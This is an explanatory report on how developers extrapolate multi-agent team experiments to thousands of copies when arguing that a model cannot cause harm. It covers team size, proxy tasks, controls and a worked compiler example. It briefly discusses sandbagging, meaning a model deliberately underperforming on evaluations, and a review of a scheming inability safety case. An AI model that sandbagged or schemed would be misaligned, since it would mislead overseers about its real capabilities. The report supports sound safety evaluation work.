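# Extrapolating population-scale AI capability from small-team agent experiments

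## What an inability claim says and why team size matters

An inability claim is the claim that an AI system cannot cause a given harm, even if it tries to or someone tells it to. Developers make such claims when they decide whether to release a model. Their evidence comes mainly from tests in which the model attempts safe stand-ins for the dangerous task and fails. These tests usually involve one copy of the model or a few copies working together, but someone who later runs the model may run thousands. Applying the test result to the larger group is an extrapolation, whether the developer fits a curve relating performance to team size or assumes that size makes no difference.

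Several papers have criticised this gap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observed that the vast majority of AI safety research had studied single AI systems. *Emergence World* (2026) makes a similar point about safety certification, in which evaluators test models in isolation and then approve deployment based on the results. Much of this literature concerns behaviour, since agents that are safe alone may misbehave together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends configuring all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds in a sandbox. An inability claim raises a different question, which is whether a large group has capabilities that a small one lacks, whatever its intentions. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an experiment in training a model to work in collectives, provides some direct evidence that it might. Performance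 rose as the organisation grew, while the model stayed the same size.

### Agents, harnesses and safety cases

An agent is one running copy of a model that can use tools over many steps, for example by running a command, reading the output, editing a file and trying again. The harness is the software that supplies the agents' tools, messages, shared files and rules for dividing the work. Team size, written N, is the number of agents working on one task at the same time. Population scale means thousands of agents or more, all copies of one model.

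*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team at the lower edge of that range. The AI company Anthropic set 1,000 agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check step by step. The team had one lead and 999 helpers, so N is 1,000 or 999 depending on whether the lead is counted, and reports of team size should specify which. Each agent had a command line and a file editor on its own virtual machine, and the harness connected them all to a shared code repository and a database, where they claimed tasks and left notes. When the agents shared a single machine instead, memory, disk or processor capacity ran out at about 100 agents, and the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs. OpenAI has used around 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics, according to Smithsonian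 Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

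### The steps of the argument

The inability argument for advanced AI took its present form in a handful of papers from 2024. The earliest of them is by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, who compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. Under an inability argument the robber is an infant and could not steal it from an unguarded table. Under a control argument the robber is able enough but sits in jail. An inability argument therefore gets no help from monitoring, access limits or refusals. It has to hold with all of them removed, and Clymer and colleagues build it in six steps:

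1. A red team, meaning a group of testers who play the attacker, lists the strategies by which users or AI systems could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. One example is breaking into a developer's servers over the network to steal the weights of a more powerful model.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks. These are safe, measurable tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. For the break-in, a proxy task might be to identify weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information.
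3. The developer shows that the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at those very tasks, for instance on demonstrations by people.
4. The developer argues that fine-tuning of this kind reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The developer argues that the failure will last through the whole period of deployment, although the system may learn and others may modify it.
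6. The developer argues that the red team is about as good as real attackers, and as the AI systems themselves, at finding harmful strategies.

The third and fourth steps concern elicitation, the effort to get a system's best performance before recording its score. Elicitation is hard because one success proves that an ability exists, but a failure may mean only that the testers chose a poor prompt or poor tools. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to cyberattacks and distinguished two ways elicitation can fall short: the evaluators may not try hard enough, or the system may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

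Clymer and colleagues rely heavily on a margin of safety for the fifth and sixth steps. The developer tests easier versions of the dangerous task and measures the gap between what the system can do and what would be harmful. If the gap is large, a better harness developed later is unlikely to close it. They rate the argument as potentially strong but say it scales poorly to more capable models, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

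*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) later revised the form by distinguishing direct arguments, which test the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which test a skill that the action is thought to require. Google DeepMind's published case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is indirect. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacks at least one of them. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining that case. They judged that the proxy tasks gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. They also could not tell whether the case covered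 the language model alone or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and surrounding software.

In August 2026, members of the same group returned to the DeepMind case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They imagined a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI coding agent write its product code, with the DeepMind case as a possible component of the company's own safety case. Spelling out what the decision-maker needed to understand led them to revise the decision, the system and the safety argument. Other recent work is more general. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, brings in methods from established safety engineering. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer reusable templates. The number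 of copies running is part of a system's boundary, and they warn that AI systems lack the well-specified boundaries on which traditional safety cases depend.

### The premise about team size

Clymer and colleagues intend an inability claim to hold even for systems on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. Those resources could run many copies of a system, so the claim covers large teams. Because the evidence typically comes from small teams, the claim also depends on the premise that failure at the tested team size implies failure at the deployed team size.

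The standard structure does not contain this premise. But Clymer and colleagues confine their six steps to one AI system or a small collection, and leave large collections to a separate stage of the safety case. There they note that many systems might jointly develop a weapon that none could develop alone. They expect ordinary capability tests to become impractical for thousands of systems, and suggest measuring how the quality of the work changes as the number of systems rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

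The papers that followed mostly treat team size as a side issue. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) listed four assumptions behind inability arguments: the developer has identified every relevant capability, the tests cover them all, the tasks are realistic, and elicitation comes close to the system's ceiling. They did not include team size, though they remarked that some capabilities may become apparent only in wide deployment. Team size would fit under elicitation, since running more copies is another way to get more out of the same model. Goemans and colleagues, whose template concerns a human attacker with AI help, left larger-scale and more frequent attacks to future research.

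The premise is doubtful on logical grounds alone, because the failure of 8 agents at a task doesn't guarantee that 10,000 would fail. An operator with 10,000 agents can leave 9,992 of them idle, so 10,000 agents at their best can do at least whatever 8 can do. It follows only that failure at 10,000 implies failure at 8, which is the reverse of what the inability argument needs.

An inability claim based on small teams can be badly wrong for a large population. Suppose that each agent, working alone, has a probability p = 0.001 of completing a dangerous task, that the agents' attempts are independent, and that one success is enough. The probability that at least one of N agents succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. A team of 8 succeeds 0.8% of the time, so an evaluator who runs 20 such teams has an 85% chance of seeing no successes and may well report an inability. A population of 10,000 would succeed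 99.995% of the time.

Copies of one model are not independent, because they share blind spots and so tend to make the same mistakes. If the 10,000 copies were equivalent to only 500 independent agents, the chance of success would drop to 39%, still about fifty times that of the team of 8. Clymer and colleagues mention the same formula as a naive model of risk across many systems and reject it, partly because a developer who notices one failed attempt can tighten security before the next. That objection matters little here, because an inability argument is made on the assumption that no developer will respond this way.

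The developer can test at full size, which makes the premise unnecessary, or support the premise by measuring several smaller team sizes and fitting a curve that predicts performance at the large one. Full-size tests are expensive. Martin puts the output of the 1,000-agent run at one-third of an earlier project's roughly 6 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or about 2 billion for one attempt at one task, and an evaluation needs many attempts at many tasks. A full-size test also covers only the size tested, and if the weights are public, no one knows how large a team someone will assemble.

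A developer with a curve of performance against team size predicts performance at the deployed size, adds an allowance for error, and checks that the result stays below the level at which harm becomes possible. The margin of safety then has to cover the whole gain from the tested size to the deployed size and any future improvement in harnesses. If an error makes the curve too flat, a dangerous system will appear unable to cause harm.

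A developer can also narrow the claim. Buhl and colleagues give a sample scope that allows for one year of improvement in prompting and surrounding software and requires a new safety case after that. A developer could also limit the scope by team size, for example to at most 1,000 agents. Such a limit is credible only if the developer can enforce it, which is feasible when the model runs on its own servers but not when anyone can download the model. A safety case that relies on this enforcement is partly an argument about control.

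### The extrapolation ratio

The extrapolation ratio is the team size a claim covers divided by the largest team size tested. For a claim about 10,000 agents based on tests of up to 8 agents, the ratio is 10,000 / 8 = 1,250. If the tests go up to 100 agents, it is 10,000 / 100 = 100.

The distance is easier to judge in doublings of team size. Tests from 1 to 8 agents span three doublings, and the claim lies another 10.3 beyond them, so the developer has to extend the curve by more than three times its length. Tests from 1 to 100 agents span 6.6 doublings and leave another 6.6 to go, so the developer extends the curve only by its own length.

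The ratio also affects how much a small error in the curve changes the prediction. Suppose output grows as N to the power b, and the data cannot settle whether b is 0.3 or 0.5. From 8 agents to 10,000, output grows 8.5-fold under the lower value and 35-fold under the higher, so the two predictions differ by a factor of about 4. From 100 agents to 10,000, it grows 4-fold or 10-fold, a difference of a factor of 2.5. A low ratio therefore limits the error from ordinary uncertainty about the slope, but the extrapolation may still be unsound, since the harness may break down or some new ability may appear between 100 and 10,000 agents.

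### What the curve measures

A curve over team size may measure the chance of success, the quality of the result, or the time to reach it, and these can change quite differently as the team grows. In Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, an earlier project with dozens of agents and a later one with 1,000 both produced a complete proof, so recording only success would miss any difference between them. The later project took 28.7 hours instead of 11 days, which is about nine times faster, and its proof was one-seventh as long, which is a gain in quality if shorter is better. These results can't serve as points on a team-size curve, because the projects also differed in the model, the harness and the lemmas available at the start, and a researcher had directed the earlier one.

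The chance of success is the measure closest to an inability claim, but it is often uninformative for small teams. If teams of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents all score zero, the data fit a curve that stays at zero and a curve that climbs steeply beyond 50 agents equally well. Quality, such as the share of a task's stages completed, can rise visibly while success is still at zero. To use quality, however, the developer must also know what level would be enough to cause harm.

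Every test has a time limit, so a team's speed can determine whether it passes. If a task needs 1,000 hours of agent work and divides perfectly, eight agents need 125 hours and fail a 48-hour test, while 100 agents finish in 10 hours and 10,000 finish in six minutes. Real tasks divide less well, because some steps have to wait for others and coordination takes effort. Even so, the eight agents in this example failed because they ran out of time, not because they lacked the ability, and a test that records only pass or fail can't distinguish between these causes.

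## Choosing proxy tasks and a measure of success

How a team's score changes with its size depends on both the task and the model, so the choice of proxy tasks determines much of the shape of the fitted curve. Four properties of a task matter most: whether the work divides into parts, whether the answer is fixed or open-ended, whether the agents can check their progress, and whether the score has a ceiling. The evaluator must also choose whether to measure a team's score at a deadline or the score it eventually reaches.

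*Avalon-M1* shows that the effect of adding agents can vary by benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks), even with the same model and harness. In its experiments, a lead agent could hire up to eight others. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks, the score rose from 21.4% for a single agent to 30.3%, 34.2% and 37.0% with limits of two, four and eight hires. On a set of olympiad proofs, it rose from 23.8% to 45.2% with a limit of four, then fell to 39.0% with a limit of eight. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it fell from 48.3% to 41.6% with a limit of eight. An evaluator would have forecast growth, a peak or a decline for the same system, depending on the benchmark.

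### Whether the work divides

Work divides if agents can do separate parts of it at the same time without waiting for one another. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most that a team can gain in this way. If workers can share out a fraction f of the work and must do the rest in sequence, N workers finish at most S times sooner than one, where

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

As N grows, f/N shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f). A team of any size can therefore finish a task that is 95% divisible at most 20 times as fast as a single agent, and a task that is 50% divisible at most twice as fast.

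*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins et al., 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team received 20 programming subtasks, assigned in advance to keep coordination simple. In the most divisible version, 18 subtasks were independent, and in the least divisible version, 16 were interdependent. Teams gained the most speed on the most divisible version and almost none on the least divisible version. Even on the most divisible version, they fell short of Amdahl's limit, which is a speedup of about 3.6 for f = 0.9 and five agents. The law is therefore more useful as an upper bound on speedup than as a forecast.

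Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, examined scores instead of speed. They compared a single agent with four team architectures:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator, meaning a coordinating agent, hands out the work and combines the results.
- Decentralised: the agents debate with one another until they agree.
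- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the work, and the agents also exchange messages directly.

The revised paper covers six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 configurations. A configuration is one model in one architecture on one benchmark. The changes below are relative to the average single-agent score.

| Benchmark | Single-agent score | Best team architecture | Worst team architecture |
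|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 0.344 | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.522 | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
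| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 0.568 | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The logs suggest why the two extremes differ. In a Finance Agent task, one agent could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined the findings. A typical PlanCraft task takes a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object. The teams divided this into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only crafting needed its own agent, and they used much of their budget on messages.

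The −70.0% reflects a poor use of the agents, since a team can always leave all but one of them idle, and a determined attacker would use them better. Kim and colleagues also gave single agents and teams the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so each member of a larger team had fewer. Someone who runs 10,000 agents usually pays for far more tokens as well. OpenAI's agents generated roughly 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, or about 13 million per agent.

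Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single-agent score and several measures of coordination. They tested it by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the configurations and predicting their scores from the rest. It explained 37.3% of the variation in the left-out scores (R² = 0.373), or 41.3% with a measure of ability taken from the benchmarks themselves. An equation with only ability, tools and agents explained 36.0%, so the coordination measures added little. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported an R² of 0.513 for an earlier version of the study, which had 180 configurations and four benchmarks.

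The equation does much better at ranking architectures. It picks the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for guessing. But it predicts absolute scores poorly on a benchmark the researchers left out entirely, and an inability claim depends on an absolute score on an unfamiliar task.

The study's range of team sizes is also narrow. Its equation covers one to four agents, so a claim about 10,000 agents would have an extrapolation ratio of 2,500. A side experiment with two Gemini models used up to nine agents, and the weaker model did best with seven. Neither result is much evidence about how thousands of agents would perform. The study supports the more modest conclusion that evaluators should not apply a curve from one task to another without first checking that the two tasks can be divided among agents in similar ways.

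How well a task divides among agents also depends on the harness. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler. While many separate tests were failing, each agent worked on a different one. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini then changed the harness to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. This let each agent look for bugs in different files, and the team made progress again. An evaluator who had stopped before this change would have measured no gain from adding agents, even though 16 agents could share the task.

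### Fixed and open-ended answers

A mathematical problem has a fixed answer. Once one agent has found it and the team has accepted it, the others can't improve the score, so the curve levels off. Finding weaknesses in a large body of software is open-ended, since each agent can add to the total as long as it finds something new. Output may keep growing well beyond the team sizes tested so far, although in the *Avalon-M1* experiment the growth rate varied with how open-ended the task was. The curve can still flatten if agents duplicate each other's findings. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small pilot whether additional agents still contribute independent evidence.

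A problem with a fixed answer may still need more than a small team. IBTimes Australia reported that OpenAI first used nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, then about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. Because the company changed both the problem and the team size, the two runs don't show whether 100 agents would have found the Navier–Stokes proof.

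Adding agents helps very little on some tasks with fixed answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group tasks to teams of up to 30 agents. In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the group recognises it. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates and relies on their errors to cancel out.

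The compensatory task used Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. A single agent came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, and the average of 30 agents did so 33.4% of the time. Errors shared by copies of the same model on a question made up about 87% of the total squared error (on a logarithmic scale), and averaging removes only the rest. An evaluator who used estimation as a proxy would see almost no improvement from adding agents, which would be misleading if the dangerous task needed only one correct attempt.

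### Checking progress

The same answers can show a large gain from adding agents or almost none, depending on whether the team can tell which answers are right. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave school mathematics problems to 13 fairly small open-weight models. On average, a single agent solved 34.3% of the problems, while 54.4% were solved by at least one agent in a team of 30. A team of 30 with a perfect checker would therefore score 54.4%. When the agents voted instead, going from 2 agents to 30 raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points.

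The difference arises because a perfect checker lets a very large team solve every problem that a single agent has any chance of solving, while voting lets it solve only those where the model's most common answer is right. When that answer is wrong, adding agents makes it more likely to win. These agents mostly had to state an answer before explaining it, which lowered their scores. The two models that reasoned first gained more from voting, with scores rising by 7.2 and 2.8 points as the team grew from 1 agent to 30.

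Longer tasks show a similar pattern. In the *Avalon-M1* experiment, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model chose among their answers. This setup beat the eight-hire organisation by 7.8 points on both web research and command-line tasks, where at least one of the eight attempts often succeeds and the selecting copy can recognise it. The organisation was ahead by 11.8 points on JobBench, where the agents had to divide the work.

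Intermediate checks also help a team divide a long project, because they show each agent what remains to be done. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received, and warned that if the checker was imperfect, the agents would solve the wrong problem.

For an inability claim, teams should be able to check their work on the proxy at least as well as they could on the dangerous task. An attacker breaking into a computer can tell whether an attempt worked. If the proxy instead had teams vote on which of several break-in plans would work, without trying any, the resulting curve would be too flat and would understate what additional agents can do. If the dangerous task is a plan whose flaws appear only after months of physical work, a proxy with instant feedback would overstate what additional agents can do. That error is on the safe side, but it may lead a developer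 to abandon a true claim.

### Scores with a ceiling

A team that already scores close to the maximum has little room to show improvement. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) studied self-organising agents in teams of up to 256, and its results clearly show this problem. A language model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of the four grades divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1.

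In one series, average quality stayed between 0.949 and 0.955 as teams with fixed roles grew from 8 agents to 64. In another, it stayed between 0.958 and 0.967 as self-organising teams grew from 64 agents to 256. Dochkina found no significant difference in quality between 64 and 256 agents and advised investing in better models instead of more agents.

The flat line does not support that advice for harder work. A score of 0.95 corresponds to 15.2 of 16 points, and the runs with 64 to 256 agents used only the easiest of the study's four levels of difficulty, single-topic tasks of three to five steps. On the hardest level, where stakeholders had conflicting interests and information was incomplete, teams of 32 and 64 agents averaged 0.614. Scores on those tasks might rise or fall as teams grow, and we can't tell which from the results on easy tasks.

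The larger teams also did little more work than the smaller ones. Token use rose by 11.8% as the number of agents went from 8 to 64, and in teams of 256 about 45% of the agents were idle. The two series don't form a single curve from 8 to 256 agents because the grading model changed between them. Teams of 64 scored 0.949 in one series and 0.964 in the other, a larger difference than any within either series.

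When success rates are near the 100% ceiling, they can hide a large improvement. Suppose that growing from 8 agents to 256 multiplies the odds of success by 12 on every task. On a task that 8 agents complete 99% of the time, the success rate rises to 99.9%, a change few evaluations could detect. On a task that they complete 1% of the time, it rises to 11%, which is much easier to detect.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent scored above about 45%, well below the maximum. This was their most robust result. Claims that agents can't do a task concern tasks where a single agent nearly always fails, which leaves a team the most room to improve. The study contains little evidence about such tasks, because none of its six benchmarks had an average single-agent score below 30%.

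An evaluator can prepare several versions of the proxy task, from easy to very hard, and fit the curve to those with mid-range scores. The hardest version, which every small team fails, still belongs in the evaluation because the claim about population-scale capability depends on it.

### The score at a deadline and the score eventually reached

Adding agents may raise the score that a team can reach, or it may only bring the same score sooner. *Avalon-M1* compares an eight-hire organisation with a single agent that had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens. On the olympiad proofs, the organisation scored 39.0% in 48 minutes per problem, and the single agent scored 38.8% in 132 minutes. Team size would therefore appear to matter a great deal with a one-hour limit, but would hardly matter with a limit of several hours.

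Very short time limits favour small teams, because a large one has to hire and plan before it can begin. When a research task had a fixed time limit, the organisation did worse than a single agent at 3 minutes and better at 5, 10 and 20. On open-ended problems that ran for 12 hours, organisations with two and four hires overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours. They finished slightly ahead, at 0.192 and 0.198 to its 0.185, while the eight-hire organisation finished slightly behind at 0.181. An evaluator could therefore get a rising, flat or falling curve from the same runs by reading the scores at different times.

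Extra time is not a good substitute for extra agents either. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) ran single agents on a machine-learning task for 12 hours. Their best scores so far averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working for 6 hours, which is the same total agent time, averaged 57.4 as a team, and the better of two independent agents averaged 57.6. An evaluator who gave one agent more time to imitate a larger team would have underestimated the team's score.

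The choice of measure should depend on the harm. If the harm is possible only within a fixed period, such as before a flaw in widely used software is due for repair, the relevant figure is the score at the end of that period. If an attacker can wait, as with a weapon design that would be as dangerous next year as today, it is the score eventually reached. A developer can't, however, justify a 72-hour limit by saying that its staff would shut the agents down after three days, because that would be an argument about control rather than capability.

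An evaluator can record the best score at every hour and read off both figures afterwards. But the 6-hour scores in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* came from agents that expected to have 12 hours, and the paper notes that an agent with a shorter deadline might have paced itself differently. In at least some runs, the evaluator should therefore use the real deadline and tell the agents about it.

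### An example: a compiler in 72 hours

Suppose a developer wants to claim that 10,000 copies of its model could not write a large attack program within 72 hours. The program would exploit a flaw that the target software's owner will repair when the 72 hours end. It would have hundreds of components, and most of the work could be divided among the copies. Testing the project directly would be dangerous.

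Writing a compiler is a harmless project with the same features. The 16 agents in Carlini's experiment used two weeks and nearly $20,000 of computation to write a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux. Newer models would probably find that task easier, so the proxy has to be harder. The evaluator could forbid internet access and require an assembler and a linker, which those agents never got to work reliably. The main score would be the share of 500 hidden open-source programs that the compiler builds correctly. A second score would be the speed of the compiled programs, which would still distinguish between good teams after the pass rate had reached its ceiling. Carlini's agents reached a 99% pass rate on most test suites, but the code their compiler produced was still slower than code from GCC with all optimisation switched off.

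Suppose the whole project takes 5,000 agent-hours. (Sixteen agents working without a break for two weeks would supply about 5,400.) Suppose also that agents must do 1% of it in sequence and can divide the rest perfectly. The sequential part takes 50 hours, so N agents need 50 + 4,950/N hours:

| Agents | Hours if 1% is sequential | Hours if 2% is sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 669 | 713 |
| 225 | 72 | 122 |
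| 10,000 | 50.5 | 100.5 |

Eight agents cannot pass a 72-hour test, because they can supply only 576 of the 5,000 agent-hours the project needs. If 1% of the work is sequential, 225 agents would finish in time. If 2% is sequential, no number of agents would, because that part alone takes 100 hours. Whether a larger population could pass therefore depends on a difference that changes an eight-agent team's finishing time by less than 7%, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide.

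A failure by eight agents at 72 hours thus shows little more than that eight copies in this harness can't finish this compiler in three days. The evaluator learns more by letting them continue. If they finish after four weeks, they lacked only time, which a larger team might make up. If they stop improving after a week because none of them can write a working linker, they lack an ability, at least at that team size. This is better evidence for the claim, although one agent in 10,000 might still succeed where eight did not. A failure by 10,000 agents at 72 hours would remove the need to extrapolate from a small team, but it would support the claim about the attack program only if the compiler were no harder to build or to divide among agents than that program.

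The compiler may be easier to divide among agents than the attack program. Textbooks describe its standard stages, so the agents can agree on a plan quickly. Good test suites exist, and GCC provides correct output for comparison, which allowed Carlini's agents to share the work on the kernel. An attack program might have no such reference, and the agents writing it might have to wait for responses from outside systems or avoid tests that would alert the target. These differences all make the compiler's curve steeper than the attack program's, so the developer would overestimate the danger.

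Other differences work in the opposite direction and could make a false claim look sound. The parts of a compiler have to fit together in one codebase, where agents often interfere with one another's changes. If the attack consisted of many small programs aimed at separate targets, the agents would hardly need to coordinate, and a few working programs might be enough to cause the harm. An attacker could also reuse existing components, while the compiler team has to start from scratch. The developer should therefore list these differences before the test and add a second proxy that divides more easily, such as repairing planted bugs in hundreds of unrelated programs within the same 72 hours.

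## Running small teams at their best

An inability claim is about the most that N copies of a model could do, so each point on the curve should show the best result a team of that size can reach. But an evaluator measures only one way of organising the team, and luck aside, its result can only match that best or fall short of it. If the shortfall is the same proportion at every size, the curve keeps its shape. Usually the proportion grows with the team, because developers build most harnesses for a few agents, and duplicated work and conflicting edits cause more trouble as agents are added. The measured curve then shows a false plateau, levelling off even though larger teams could do more.

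Suppose the best possible output of N agents is the square root of N, so that 16 agents can produce four times as much as one. A harness gets the full output from teams of 1, 2 and 4, but only 80% of it from 8 agents and 60% from 16. The evaluator records outputs of 1, 1.41, 2, 2.26 and 2.4, which look like ordinary diminishing returns. A power curve fitted to these points has an exponent of 0.32 instead of 0.5. It predicts that 10,000 agents would produce 21 times as much as one agent, but their best possible output would be 100 times as much.

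### Controls at each team size

To find out what a team can do and why, an evaluator needs three set-ups at each size:

- One agent with the team's whole budget: a single agent may use as many tokens, actions or hours as the entire team.
- Best of N: N agents work separately, without messages, and the best result counts.
- The communicating team: N agents share messages and files.

If the single agent with the whole budget does as well as the team, extra computation explains the gain, and the developer should extrapolate from computation rather than team size. If best of N does as well, the messages between agents add nothing. If the team beats both, coordination itself improves performance.

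The curve should use the highest of the three scores, provided that the set-up could meet the deadline. In the compiler example, one agent with the budget of eight would need 576 hours, so its score could not count under a 72-hour limit. That score would still help to explain the team's result.

In *Avalon-M1*, eight-hire organisations beat single agents on most benchmarks, but these controls show that most of the benefit came from additional computation. The token-matched single agent recovered about four-fifths of the gain, and the eight separate agents scored within a point of the organisation on average, although the organisation achieved its gain sooner.

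When researchers match budgets, they also have to specify what they are matching. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building web applications. With Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, a team cost 5.1 times as much as a single agent. Most of the extra cost came from cached input, the stored context that each agent rereads at every step. The team's helpers read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, while a single agent read 55 million. A comparison that matched only output tokens would have missed most of the extra cost.

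Best of N is the cheapest control, because one pool of solo runs supplies the score for every N up to the size of the pool. If s of n solo runs succeed, the chance that N runs drawn from the pool include at least one success is

1 − C(n − s, N) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N runs from n. One success in 64 runs gives 5/64, or 7.8%, for the best of five. For numerical scores, the evaluator averages the highest score over all possible selections of N runs. Near the full size of the pool, this average depends on one or two exceptional runs, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest N of interest.

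### One large team or several small ones

An operator with 100 agents can also divide them into separate teams and keep the best team's result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, published in November 2026, tested this with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. The agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, which included speeding up code for graphics processors, formalising a proof and exploiting a browser flaw. A program scored every submission. Team members each had their own machine and shared a forum, but had no manager or assigned roles.

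On four of the tasks, the researchers also ran single teams of up to 100 agents. Scores rose at first, then fell on all four between 64 and 100 agents. But 100 agents working as ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. On two of them, even 100 agents that never communicated beat the single team. The model, the number of agents and the working time were the same in each case, so the decline came from how the agents were organised and doesn't show that running more than about 64 copies of this model is pointless.

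Each team size above ten had only one to five runs, so chance may account for part of the decline. The forum may also have contributed, because in teams of 64 and 100 its index listed only the newest posts and those an agent had not yet read. Copying is another possible cause. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying spreads progress quickly in a small team but can make a large one settle on a single approach too early.

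The paper explains the advantage of several teams with a simple statistical model. Suppose the scores of teams of k agents follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the budget covers B agents, or B/k teams. The expected best score is then

V = μ + σ × a(B/k)

where a(n) is the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task about classifying the nodes of a graph, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The model therefore predicts 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 for the best of 100 separate agents and 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 for the best of ten teams. A single team of 100 is one draw and gets no such bonus. To keep up, it would need an average of 92.1, which is 13 points more than a team of ten.

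For 9 of the 12 tasks, this model correctly predicted whether teams of ten would do better than separate agents. It was less reliable where scores were far from normally distributed, for instance because many runs failed outright.

Teams had the largest advantage on tasks where single agents rarely succeeded, which are the tasks that inability claims are about. On the proof task, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. On the browser exploit, the teams' advantage was 16.7%. According to the paper's ethics statement, evaluating only single agents may understate what parallel teams can do.

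Having a manager also affected the scores. The researchers tried teams of ten in which one agent assigned all the work and the others could communicate only with it. On all three tasks reported, these teams did worse than both the unmanaged teams and separate agents. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average unmanaged team scored 76.5. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results on financial analysis with a central coordinator, so an evaluator can't choose one structure in advance for every task.

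The best structure may change during a project. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a supervising agent watched a team write code for graphics processors, diagnosed why progress had stopped and redesigned the team. After three successive versions of the team failed on the same component, the supervisor gave that component to one agent, which could not change the main program, and had another agent improve the rest. The first agent concluded that its component was a dead end, but the second made the program 44% faster.

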